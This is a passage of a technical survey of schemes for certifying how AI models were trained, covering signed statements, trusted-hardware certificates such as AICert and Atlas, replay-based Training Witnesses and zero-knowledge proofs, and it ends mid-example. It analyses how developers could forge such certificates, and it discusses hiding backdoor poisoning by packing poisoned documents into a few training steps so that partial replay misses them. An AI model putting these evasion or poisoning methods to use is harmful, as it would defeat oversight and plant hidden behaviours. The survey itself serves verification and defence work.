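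Gan and Ghodsi have built one part of such a system, a check that training data matches what its supplier signed. Training usually shuffles data from several suppliers together, so an ordinary hash, which depends on the order of the items, would not work. They use a type of hash that can be added up. For two sets A and B with no items in common:

`hash(A and B together) = hash(A) + hash(B)`

The system keeps a running total for each supplier and compares it with the signed total only after a full pass through the data, so the model may already have trained on an altered item by the time the developer discovers it. With small batches, keeping and comparing the totals took 13% of the data-processing time for a set of images and 5% for a set of text. An outsider would have to trust the developer's claim that it had run the check.

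A valid signature does not make a claim true, so CoSAI asks users to decide which signers to trust, and to trust a signer less if one of its claims turns out to be false. This deters only signers with a reputation to protect. Someone using a throwaway email account can sign a false claim, abandon the account and start again with another.

Lying is harder when different parties sign different claims, because a liar would have to corrupt or deceive several of them. An outside tester could sign the benchmark score, the supplier could sign the dataset, and the training pipeline could sign its own record under a workload identity. However, the developer usually controls the pipeline, so a workload identity protects better against a single rogue employee than against a dishonest company.

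A signature can help a developer show that someone altered its model after release, but it is no defence if the original model caused the harm. A signed false statement could also be evidence against the developer. CoSAI therefore goes too far when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

Meiklejohn and colleagues consider the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are still changing too quickly, and that any workable solution would add too much overhead. They reply that attackers are already exploiting these weaknesses, and that a signature holding a publisher to a specific release is a useful first step. They also found that signing adds very little time to hashing, which answers the objection about overhead, and any training certificate would need a hash of the weights anyway.

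Their case is strong for tampered downloads and impostors, which signatures can expose without any evidence about training. Low use of earlier signatures is a reason for caution, but Sigstore removes one obstacle, since developers no longer have to look after a signing key for years. The Python Package Index, which had dropped its older signatures, adopted signed statements based on Sigstore in November 2024, and Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages, followed in January 2025, according to Sigstore.

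## Certificates issued by trusted hardware: AICert, AIBoMGen and Atlas

A company that controls its own training pipeline can make the pipeline sign anything. Keeping the signing key away from the company makes lying harder. AICert and Atlas keep the key in the hardware of the machine that does the training. AIBoMGen uses ordinary hardware, but an outside platform runs the training and holds the key.

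The resulting records are similar. Trusted software hashes the code, settings and data, runs the training, hashes the final weights and puts all the hashes in one signed statement. If nobody could interfere with this process, the statement shows which code turned which files into which weights. It can also support the claim that the developer used only those files, provided that the job had no network connection and the software hashed everything it loaded.

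### AICert: measurements from boot to final weights

Mithril Security, a Paris start-up, built AICert with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presented it as a proof of concept. AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers.

A TPM contains registers that the machine resets when it starts. Software cannot write a chosen value into the registers AICert uses. It can only combine a new hash with the value already there:

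`new value = H(old value, hash of the next component)`

Each piece of startup software hashes the next piece and adds the hash to a register before running that next piece. A tampered operating system might hide itself once running, but its hash would already be in the register. The only practical way to reach the register's expected final value is to load the same components in the same order.

A developer who uses AICert starts a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud from a fixed operating-system image. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* and the project's code give these uses for the registers:

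| Register | What it records | How the user checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Firmware | Against values known in advance |
| 4 | Operating-system kernel and startup files, including the network rules | Against values known in advance |
| 12, 13 | Extra kernel options and system extensions | Must be zero, because AICert allows none |
| 15 | Certificate of the server that runs the job | By hand |
| 14 | Base model, dataset and other inputs | By hand |
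| 8 | Final weights | By hand |

In Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), the developer's settings file must specify exact versions of the base model and dataset. The sample file uses TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and a small dataset of instructions and answers. The server downloads and hashes the model and dataset, then runs a standard fine-tuning tool in a container that has no access to outside networks.

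When training ends, the server hashes the weights and requests a quote from the TPM, which is a signed copy of the registers. The certificate consists of this quote and readable details of the model, dataset, settings and computation used. The computation figure is the training software's own count. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* notes that this is more accurate than multiplying the GPU's maximum speed by the training time. Like any record of a single run, the certificate cannot show that the developer stayed under a legal threshold.

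A user's copy of the AICert software checks the signature and the startup registers. The user has to compare the remaining hashes with trusted values, because the software cannot determine which dataset the user expects. Some of those hashes use SHA-1, which is a weakness because researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. A dishonest developer who prepared the dataset could try to create two versions of it with the same hash.

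The user no longer has to trust the developer, but must trust Microsoft and Mithril's software. Azure provides a virtual TPM, software that imitates the chip, so a dishonest cloud operator could interfere with the measurements. The GPU also does not sign its own report.

AICert certifies only fine-tuning, so the certificate identifies the base model but not the data it was trained on. A developer could secretly train a model on pirated books, use it as the base for a certified run on clean data, and receive a truthful certificate. Millet's claim in *AICert v1.0* that AICert lets developers prove they did not train on copyrighted, biased or non-consensual personal data is therefore too strong. Mithril Security is more careful in its documentation, where it tells users to check the content of the code and data independently.

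Mithril Security advertises that AICert does not slow training, which is plausible because the TPM is used only before and after the run. Hashing large files still takes time, however. At release, AICert worked only on Azure and with public data, and no outside party had audited it. The developer receives the certificate as a file and has to distribute it. Mithril Security suggested storing certificates on a public ledger, but the published workflow does not include that step.

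AICert appears to be abandoned. The public code in Mithril Security's repository was last changed on 25 June 2024, a month before the Future of Life Institute announced the project, and was still unchanged a year later. According to Sifted's *H Company quietly acquires open-source AI agents startup* (2025), Mithril turned to web agents in early 2024. H Company, another Paris start-up, bought it later that year, and Mithril's founder has since left. The code is still open for others to use, but its developers warned against using it in production.

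### AIBoMGen: a training platform as issuer

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so a company can quickly find out whether it uses a component with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also lists datasets, base models and training settings. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for AI.

An AIBOM that the developer fills in by hand is no more reliable than a model card. Generating one automatically after release doesn't solve this. The tool ALOHA, for example, builds AIBOMs from a model's Hugging Face page, so it copies any false statement the developer made there.

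In *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), the training platform writes the AIBOM instead. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings. The platform runs the job in an isolated container, records the software environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the results. Developers cannot run their own code or log in to the training machines, because either would let them falsify the record.

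The platform also produces a record in the format of in-toto, a framework for documenting how people make software. In in-toto, whoever performs a step signs a "link" that lists the files that went in and the files that came out. A separate "layout" specifies which steps should happen, in what order, and who may perform them. A shortened link for a training job might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "train",
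  "materials": {
    "dataset.zip": { "sha256": "a41c..." },
    "base-model.keras": { "sha256": "09fe..." }
  },
  "products": {
    "trained-model.keras": { "sha256": "c7d2..." },
    "metrics.json": { "sha256": "51b8..." }
  }
}
```

Another framework, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), grades how well a build process protects such records. Level 1 requires a record of the build process. At level 2 a hosted platform must sign the record, and at level 3 the platform must also keep its signing key out of reach of the build job. AIBoMGen applies much the same idea to training.

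The platform offers a verifier four checks:

- For a complete AIBOM, it checks the format, the signature and the in-toto link that the AIBOM refers to.
- For an in-toto link alone, it checks the signature and whether the recorded step followed the layout.
- For a single file, such as the trained model, it computes the hash and compares it with the one in the link.
- For a whole job, it fetches every file named in the link from its own storage and hashes them all again.

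These checks run on the platform's servers, so a compromised platform could approve a forged record. A cautious verifier would check signatures on their own machine with the platform's public key. That would not help if someone stole the single private key that the prototype uses to sign everything. The prototype also does not use a transparency log, although Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding Sigstore's.

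Producing the AIBOM took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds per job on average, which was 3% of the training time for the shortest jobs (13 seconds) and under 0.2% for the longest (almost four minutes). All the tests ran on one computer with a consumer GPU. The timing experiment varied the length of training rather than the size of the files, so it provides little evidence about large models, which take far longer to hash.

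The prototype supports only classification and regression on images and tables, using the TensorFlow library, so it cannot train a language model. Vandendriessche and colleagues accept this limit in order to block custom code, and they do not intend the prototype for production. They suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform. Frontier developers would probably object because they would have to give the operator their training data and weights. Vandendriessche and colleagues propose later running the platform's workers inside enclaves, which could reduce the operator's access to the data and weights and allow more custom code.

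### Atlas: a chain of records from data to deployment

AICert and AIBoMGen each certify a single training job. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system designed at Intel Labs to connect the records of many jobs, possibly run by different companies.

In Atlas, producers create datasets and models, service providers run the computers, and hubs distribute the files. Any of them might be dishonest. A producer might hide a dataset, a service provider might skip part of the training to save money, and a hub might swap one model for another. Atlas assumes that the verifiers, the users and the operator of the transparency service are honest.

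Each service provider runs its jobs inside an enclave, together with a program called the attestation client. The client hashes everything that enters or leaves the job, monitors the run and signs a record with a key generated in the enclave. The record also contains the hashes of the records for the job's inputs. Leaving out the hardware reports, a short chain looks like this:

`A1 = sign(H(raw text), H(cleaned text))`
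`A2 = sign(H(cleaned text), H(base model), H(weights), H(A1))`
`A3 = sign(H(weights), H(test results), H(A2))`

Someone who receives the test results can follow the chain back to the raw text. If a company later replaced `A1` with a more flattering record, the new record's hash would not match the one in `A2`. A record for deployment can extend the chain in the same way.

The transparency service keeps the records in a log built on Rekor, the log that Sigstore uses. It also stores the expected hashes of approved files and software. Before a job uses a file, the verification service checks who signed the file's record and whether the hash matches the expected value. It then checks the hardware report for the job that produced the file, and finally traces the file's history as far back as the verifier requires. In the prototype, the verification service is part of the attestation client, which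 runs on the service provider's system. An outside verifier would want to run it separately.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs. One adapted BERT, an early language model, and covered the process from the pre-trained model to deployment. The other ran on Intel processors and adapted versions of bge-reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. These versions were built on two base models of about two billion parameters each. Training overhead stayed below 8%, and for BERT most of it came from generating the records. Storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half.

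These results suggest that Atlas can fit into ordinary fine-tuning without slowing it much, but Spoczynski and colleagues call them preliminary and give only the one upper limit for both jobs. They left attestation of GPUs and training across several machines to future work. A follow-up paper, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski, 2025), proposes moving the integrity checks onto the GPU to keep up with models larger than 100 GB.

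If a producer collects the raw text before any Atlas client is involved, the chain starts after that step, and verifiers have to rely on the producer's claim about where the text came from.

### Hashing data as the model reads it

Atlas hashes whole files, so when a dataset is too large for the enclave's memory, a dishonest machine owner could let the enclave hash a clean file on disk and then change the file before the training program reads it.

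Laminator, an earlier system by Duddu and colleagues, avoids the gap by keeping the whole computation inside an Intel enclave. It hashes the inputs and outputs of a task, such as training a model or measuring its accuracy, and the hardware signs the hashes. The signed results form a "property card", a model card with evidence attached. This approach worked for small classifiers on CPUs, but language models need GPUs and far more data.

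Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended the idea to an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, each of which reports its own configuration. Their system hashes each training example at the moment the program reads it. Like Gan and Ghodsi's check on suppliers' data, the system combines the hashes in a way that does not depend on their order, in this case by multiplying them:

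`total = h(example 1, 1) × h(example 2, 2) × h(example 3, 3) × ...  (mod q)`

Here `q` is a large prime. Each hash includes the example's position in the dataset, so the total changes if someone swaps two examples on the disk. Like the dataset proofs of Meiklejohn and colleagues, this method would be vulnerable to a large quantum computer.

Hashing an example takes about 2.5 milliseconds, so it slows training proportionally less when the machine does more work on each example. When Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a collection of books, hashing from disk lengthened the run from 401 to 425 minutes. If the dataset fitted in memory, the system could hash it once, which took about two seconds. Fine-tuning models of four to eight billion parameters took at most about 2% longer. These figures exclude the overhead of the enclave itself, because the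 comparison runs also used one.

### Which parties the verifier has to trust

| System | Issuer | Where the certificate goes | Whom the verifier trusts | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICert | Azure's virtual TPM | A file given to the developer | Microsoft and Mithril's software | No slowdown during training |
| AIBoMGen | The training platform | The platform's storage | The platform operator | Under 0.4 seconds per small job |
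| Atlas | An enclave on an Intel processor | A transparency log | Intel and the log operator | Under 8% of training time |
| PAL\*M | An enclave on an Intel processor, with a GPU report | Whoever requested the job | Intel and NVIDIA | 24 minutes on a 401-minute run |

Enclaves reduce the need to trust the cloud operator. AICert and AIBoMGen require that trust, but it may be reasonable if the operator has no stake in the claim. A hospital could rely on an AICert certificate for a model that a small company fine-tuned on Azure, but it would have little reason to rely on one for Microsoft's own models, because Microsoft would be both the developer and the cloud operator.

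The log operator has less power than the others. It cannot forge a hardware signature, and independent witnesses like those used for web certificates could detect it showing different logs to different users.

In every system, the verifier must also trust the measured software. AICert and AIBoMGen use fixed training programs that outsiders can inspect once. Atlas accepts almost any pipeline, which suits developers better, but if the code is secret, an outsider can learn very little from its hash about what it does. The code could even contain hidden training data.

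### Truthful reports about mislabelled data

Like any proof of training, a certificate issued by trusted hardware does not show whether a company had a licence for its training data. If the company names a file of pirated novels `licensed-books` and trains on it inside a perfectly secure enclave, the hardware will correctly certify which program turned that file into which weights. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for poisoned data, meaning examples chosen to make a model misbehave. The platform will accept and certify a poisoned file if its format is valid.

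Developers can prove some properties of secret data by running another program in the enclave. For example, the program could search the dataset for the questions in a public benchmark and sign the result without revealing anything else. Chantasantitam and colleagues built this kind of certificate for simple statistics about a dataset. When the data was read from disk, the job took 577 minutes instead of 332, but a developer has to run it only once per dataset. When the data fitted in memory, the job took a few seconds longer.

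No program can tell from the text of a novel whether the publisher agreed to its use. To establish this, a verifier needs a signed statement from the publisher that names the same dataset hash, or an auditor who has seen the contract. A hardware certificate makes such a statement more useful because it shows that the developer trained on the dataset the publisher approved. The exclusion proofs of Meiklejohn and colleagues don't show that the developer trained on the committed dataset, but an enclave can check this.

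### Enclaves on AI chips in 2026

Until recently, enclaves ran only on CPUs, which are too slow for training large models. NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have a confidential mode that lets the GPU work inside the protected area. For older GPUs, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a workaround in which an unprotected GPU does most of the computation and an enclave on the CPU recomputes a random sample of it.

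*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that the mode slowed a well-configured job on one GPU by less than 1% and training on eight GPUs by 10–13%. Nearly all the slowdown in training came from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange. At that rate, a 90-day training run would take 9 to 12 days longer. A developer might accept that delay to meet a legal requirement, but probably not to get a voluntary certificate.

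Those eight GPUs were in one machine. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs, with eight per machine, would have at least 1,250 CPUs to attest in addition to the GPUs, and the certificate would have to cover the messages between machines. One corrupted machine could send false updates that affect the final weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues note that their dataset hashes would be easy to combine, since each machine could hash its own share of the data and the verifier could multiply the hashes. They leave corrupted machines and the complexity of verification to future research. None of the systems described here has certified the training of a large model across many machines.

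Hardware reports also usually describe the software as it was when the enclave started, so an attacker might exploit a flaw in the training software during the run without changing the report. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks a program's writes to memory while it runs and adds the result to the report. With the monitor, requests to simple decision trees took 1.07 times as long on average, and requests to small neural networks took 2.13 times as long. The monitor is designed for models answering requests, so the slowdown for training is unknown, but doubling the length of a large training run would be far too expensive.

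The security record of enclaves is poor. In 2018 researchers used software alone to extract the keys that signed reports from Intel's SGX enclaves. Manufacturers have since patched many other leaks. In October 2025 an attack called TEE.fail, which required physical access to the server, extracted signing keys from a newer Intel processor. An attacker with those keys could forge reports, including ones that made an unprotected GPU job look protected.

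Chip makers generally do not promise protection against physical attacks, and both Atlas and PAL\*M exclude them. This exclusion is easier to accept when the developer rents a data centre and never touches the machines. But the largest developers often own or control their data centres, so a developer with a motive to forge a certificate could open the server. Extracting one key might be enough to forge it, because verifiers normally accept a report from any genuine processor. The developer could then use ordinary machines to train a model on pirated books, and use the key to sign a certificate for a clean dataset.

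Verifiers could make this harder by accepting reports only from listed machines in data centres that an independent party controls. They could also reject reports from processors without the latest security updates. A manufacturer can revoke an extracted key once it learns of the theft. As with a developer's stolen signing key, verifiers could keep trusting older certificates only if they knew when the theft happened, and an owner who extracted the key from its own machine would have no reason to tell anyone.

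## Training Witnesses: a signed record checked by partial replay

A developer that owns its data centre may be able to forge a certificate signed by its own chips. Replay provides a different kind of evidence. A person or program repeats part of the recorded training run to check whether the record is true.

### Earlier schemes based on replay

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for the owner of a stolen model to prove that they trained it. The owner saves checkpoints at regular intervals and lists the data used between them. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the steps that follow and compares the result with the next checkpoint. To save computation, the verifier replays only the intervals where the model changed most in each pass through the data, on the theory that forgeries contain unusually large changes. The verifier also allows a small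 error, because different hardware gives slightly different numbers.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed that a forger could exploit either compromise, by hiding false steps within the permitted error or by steering the verifier towards steps that would pass. The group, which included all seven of the scheme's inventors, concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

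*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test based on the fact that language models briefly memorise the text they have just trained on. A verifier can test each checkpoint for traces of the data that supposedly came just before it, using about 1.3% of the original run's computation. The developer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so changing one document afterwards would scramble the whole order. The memorisation tests are good at revealing missing data but can't reveal additions, because the verifier doesn't know which extra documents to test for.

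Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, proposed checking a run only if a client becomes suspicious. An auditor then repeats the entire run, and both sides build a Merkle tree from the hashes of their checkpoints. If the roots differ, the two sides work down the tree to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating one short stretch of training, but only after the auditor has repeated the full run.

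### Why two honest runs can differ

Computers round most numbers after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits:

`(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100`
`100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101`

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and different models of GPU split it differently. Many training programs have a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine, but Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, stress that another type of chip may still give a different result. The differences start in the last bits and grow because each training step builds on the one before, so an auditor's hashes would not match the developer's even if both were honest.

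Srivastava and colleagues dealt with this by calculating at higher precision than the model needs and then rounding. Two GPUs can still round in opposite directions when a value falls near the midpoint, so the developer logs the direction in those cases and the auditor copies it. This gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

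Another solution is to fix the order of every operation. Donaghy and colleagues did this for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can replay any of its training steps on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and get exactly the same bits. *CertiSum* (2026) achieved identical training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs in a low-precision number format. However, *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of attention, a core operation in language models, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. Even so, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 as a frontier model with fully deterministic training software.

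Liu and Sharma avoid differences between chips by replaying each selected step on the machine doing the training, moments after the original step. The check on the developer therefore runs on the developer's own computer, and most of the design of Training Witnesses is meant to make that check believable.

### What the record of each step contains

The system has three parties. The trainer is the developer's training program. The prover is a second program on the same machine, which records the run, replays some steps and signs the certificate. The verifier checks the certificate. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer may cheat and that it controls the machine's memory and storage. They trust only the small part of the prover that holds the signing keys.

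Before training starts, the prover records hashes of the initial state and of the compiled program that performs one training step. It then builds up a record of every step:

| Stage | What the prover records |
|---|---|
| Before the step | A sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the data |
| After the step | A new sketch and a new hash of the optimizer state |
| Selection | A random number that decides whether to replay the step |
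| Replay, if selected | One randomly chosen weight, as first calculated and as replayed |
| Checkpoint, if the developer saves one | A hash of all the weights and the values of a few random ones |

The optimizer state is usually a set of running averages that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. The prover calculates the random number from the entries above it in the table, so the developer must commit to the result of a step before learning whether the prover will replay it. In a replay, the prover restores the earlier state, runs the recorded program on the recorded data and compares the results.

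As in Atlas, each record contains a hash of the previous one. The prover also signs each record with a new key derived from a hash of the previous key. Someone who stole the key at step 5,000 could forge later records but not earlier ones.

The prover hashes the data in two ways. An ordinary cryptographic hash ties the exact batch to the record. A rolling hash covers every run of L consecutive tokens, the word fragments that language models read:

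`hash = t1 × a^(L−1) + t2 × a^(L−2) + ... + tL  (mod p)`

Here `t1` to `tL` are the token numbers, `a` is a fixed base and `p` is a large prime. A newspaper could hash passages from one of its articles in the same way and look for those hashes in the certificate. This would find any verbatim passage of at least L tokens, even in the middle of a longer document. Changing one comma would hide only the windows that contain it, whereas a hash of the whole file would no longer match. This method would still miss paraphrased text.

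### How the weight sketch works

Saving all the weights at every step would take too much space, so the prover calculates a few weighted sums for each row of weights, called a sketch, and keeps a hash of the sums. Suppose a row has two weights, x and y, and the sketch is 2x + 3y. Changing either weight alone changes the sum, so a cheat would have to change both, for example by raising x by 3 and lowering y by 2. In general, if the sketch has l sums for a row, a change that leaves them all the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row.

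The sketch connects one step to the next. The sketch after step 1,000 must match the sketch before step 1,001, which makes it hard for a developer to train honestly and then swap the weights between steps. A user who downloads the finished model can also calculate its sketch and look for it in the certificate.

The sketch alone doesn't reveal a false step. If a developer slips an extra document into a batch, the prover will make a correct sketch of the resulting weights. The discrepancy appears only when someone replays the step without the extra document and gets a different result.

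### What a 1% replay rate can catch

Liu and Sharma replay each step with a probability of 1%. The chance of replaying at least one of k false steps is then `1 − 0.99^k`. Higher rates catch more:

| False steps | 1% replayed | 5% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 460 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If the share of steps replayed is fixed, the chance of detecting 460 false steps is about the same whether they make up almost half of a 1,000-step run or less than 0.05% of a million-step run. Random replay is therefore good at exposing large-scale cheating in long runs but poor at finding a few false steps. To have a 99% chance of catching a single false step, the prover would have to replay 99% of the run.

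A developer could also abandon any run in which the prover caught it cheating, and start again. With 100 false steps, a run escapes detection 37% of the time, so the developer would need fewer than three attempts on average. Liu and Sharma estimate that a cheat would need 100 full runs, but that is true only for about 460 false steps. They also propose a better protection, in which the verifier registers each run under a one-time number and counts an abandoned run as a failure. This works only if the verifier knows about the run from the start.

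The formula gives only the chance of selecting a false step, and assumes that replaying the step always exposes it. The prover compares the sketch, the whole optimizer state and one random weight, so a change that affected only the weights and left every sum in the sketch intact could go undetected in a replay. If the change altered 11 weights in a model with a billion, checking one random weight would have an 11-in-a-billion chance of finding it. The worst-case guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove is therefore much weaker than the formula suggests. Ordinary cheating, such as training on extra data, would normally change the optimizer state too, so a replay would expose it.

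Selecting suspicious steps can make replay more efficient, but only if the false steps look unusual. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) designed an audit for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. The auditor combines random selection with a preference for steps with unusual changes in the loss (the model's error on its training data) or the weights. They calculated how many replays this method and purely random selection would each need for a 90% chance of selecting a false step, then timed audits of those sizes on an honest run. For two cases of tampering with the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, their method took 49% and 67% less time than random selection. For skipped updates, which seldom looked unusual, it took 38% longer. They had to know where the false steps were to calculate the number of replays, and a real auditor would not know this.

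### Cost and detection in the experiments

Liu and Sharma tested language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When they split the largest model across two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Replaying 1% of the steps should add about 1% to the computation. For a smaller model, most of the extra time went on writing the certificate and copying the optimizer state in case the prover needed it for a replay.

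The prover could copy the state less often and replay from the last copy. If it copies the state at a fraction r of steps, the average extra cost per step is:

`copy cost × r + ½ × replay cost × p × (1/r − 1)`

If the probability of a replay, p, is 1% and copying the state takes as much work as replaying one step, the prover minimizes the extra work by copying the state about once every 14 steps. The extra work is then about 14% of what it would be if the prover copied the state at every step.

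These measurements cover only 100 million tokens of training on two GPUs, so they provide little evidence about runs on thousands of GPUs. Copying slowed training least when the model was split between GPUs, because it could happen while the GPUs were exchanging data. Large runs also split models between GPUs, which is encouraging, but they have many more machines to coordinate.

Liu and Sharma tested detection by replacing some of the declared text, adding undeclared text, or leaving declared text out. Their system caught nearly all the cases in which the amount was large enough, according to earlier research, to poison a model. Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests could not reliably detect additions. A third system, which saves and replays complete states, was much slower.

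However, Liu and Sharma spread the altered text evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random replay. Donaghy and colleagues warn that partial checks can miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), because a few data points may be enough to create one. Suppose an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents. If each is in a different training step, replaying 1% of the steps has a 92% chance of catching the attack. If the attacker can fit them all into five steps and the backdoor still works, the chance falls to 5%.

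Liu and Sharma also tried to change a model's behaviour without changing its sketch. They started with an honestly trained model of 100 million parameters and optimised its weights against the published sketch. The sketch detected every altered model they reported. This is evidence that the sketch resists one method of attack, but it doesn't strengthen the worst-case proof.

### A signing program on the developer's machine

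The developer could try to read the prover's keys or make the prover sign false records. Liu and Sharma therefore obfuscate the signing program, scrambling its code to make it hard to understand. They assume that the developer cannot alter the program, copy its code or imitate it. If a developer extracted the root signing key, it could write a complete certificate for a run that never happened. The random replays would not reveal the forgery, because the developer could invent them too.

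There is little evidence that the program could withstand a determined attack. Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to forge a certificate, and it failed after eight hours. They did not conduct a full professional security audit. For white-box cryptography, the technique they use to hide the keys, they cite a 2003 paper whose design cryptographers broke in 2004. The prover also shares some software with the developer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection against interference there as "best-effort".

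This may be good enough for scientific publishing, where few researchers would spend months reverse-engineering a program to improve a benchmark score. A company facing a large copyright claim would have a much stronger motive, and a government bound by a treaty would have the resources as well.

In the theoretical version of Training Witnesses, a zero-knowledge proof that the prover ran correctly can replace the obfuscation. Liu and Sharma chose obfuscation for their working system because it is faster. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an alternative for fine-tuning, in which the developer records hashes during training and an enclave later repeats the parts that the client selects. The client must trust the enclave's manufacturer. Xia and colleagues give the replay to an outside auditor, who doesn't need to trust any program on the developer's machine but must see the relevant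 data and checkpoints. They repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and matched every bit, so exact replay is feasible for models larger than those Liu and Sharma tested.

### What the developer has to disclose

The verifier needs the complete initial state of the run, including the starting weights. For a model trained from scratch, these should be random, and the developer could derive them from a hash of the dataset, as Choi and colleagues propose. As with AICert, a certificate for fine-tuning contains no information about the data used to train the starting model. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier could spot large amounts of hidden information by inspecting the starting weights. This is optimistic, because nobody can read a list of training documents from a weights file. Jia and colleagues made a better proposal in 2021, that the starting model and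 every model it came from should have their own certificates.

A developer could also hide data inside the training program, since the verifier may see only the program's hash. Liu and Sharma therefore limit the program's size, which can keep out a large dataset but might not keep out a few hundred documents.

The other checks a verifier can make depend on how open the model is. If the developer publishes its data, training procedure and weights, a verifier can confirm which data the developer used and check that it did not include benchmark questions. If the developer publishes only the weights, a verifier can still check for particular benchmark questions but cannot confirm the full dataset. This leaves the data only partly secret, because anyone who guesses a passage can look for its hash. The system offers no checks for a model available only through an online service.

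### A public leaderboard as a registry

Liu and Sharma run a leaderboard that works as a small registry of training certificates. They built it to help researchers compare methods fairly, since undeclared training data can make a new method look better than it is. The developer's machine sends the certificate to the site during training. The site checks the records as they arrive, compares the data hashes with those of known text collections, and shows how much of the training text it has identified. Developers can also list unverified runs.

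After checking a run, the site signs the result and stores it with a Bloom filter, a compact summary of the data hashes. A search of the filter may wrongly show a hash as present but never as absent, which suits someone who wants to confirm that a benchmark question was left out. The site can also store a signed record of a model's benchmark answers, but it does not check the scoring. Liu and Sharma describe no transparency log or outside witnesses for the site, so visitors must trust its operators not to change or remove results.

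A verifier can check a certificate by reading it once from start to finish, using the same small amount of memory however long it is. The certificate's size and the checking time grow in proportion to the length of the run and also increase with model size. Rolling hashes take up much of the space, because there is one for almost every token. At eight bytes per hash, a run on a trillion tokens would produce about eight terabytes of them.

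## Zero-knowledge certificates for fine-tuning and for finished models

A certificate from Training Witnesses is only as reliable as the signing program on the developer's machine. A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on that machine, so the developer cannot prove a false statement by changing the hardware or software.

Developers can use zero-knowledge proofs to certify the training process or the finished model. For the process, a developer can prove, for example, that they started from certain committed weights, carried out the declared training steps on a committed dataset and arrived at the final weights. For the finished model, they can prove, for example, that it reaches a certain score on an auditor's test. Certifying the process requires proving every step, so the computation needed grows with the length of the run. Proving a test score takes the same amount of computation however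 long training took, but it gives no information about the training data.

### Turning a training step into equations

Proof systems use whole numbers modulo a large prime `p`, so a result wraps round to zero when it reaches `p`, and a negative number such as −4 becomes `p − 4`. The developer turns fractions into whole numbers by multiplying them by a fixed scale and rounding. With a scale of 1,000, 0.7312 becomes 731. The proof therefore covers a rounded version of training, although researchers have also proposed proving the floating-point arithmetic that AI chips normally use.

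Take a model with a single weight, `w`, that multiplies its input `x` by `w` to predict `y`. Suppose `w` is 3, `x` is 2 and the correct answer `y` is 10. One training step consists of four equations:

`a = w × x` (the prediction, 6)
`e = a − y` (the error, −4)
`g = e × x` (the slope, −8)
`8 × w' = 8 × w − g` (the new weight, 4)

The new prediction is 8, which is closer to 10. The last equation uses a learning rate of 1/8, written without a fraction. The developer commits to `w`, `x`, `y` and `w'`, then proves that it knows values of `a`, `e` and `g` that satisfy all four equations. Cryptographers call these secret values the witness. A step for a language model has the same parts, but its witness contains billions of numbers.

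### Checking a long sum with sumcheck

Language models spend most of their computation on multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result is a sum of products. A method from the early 1990s called sumcheck lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weights are 2, 5, 3 and 6, and the developer claims:

`1×2 + 2×5 + 3×3 + 4×6 = 45`

Number the four positions in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and call the two digits `s` and `t`. These formulas then reproduce the two lists:

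`input(s, t) = 1 + 2s + t`
`weight(s, t) = 2 + s + 3t`

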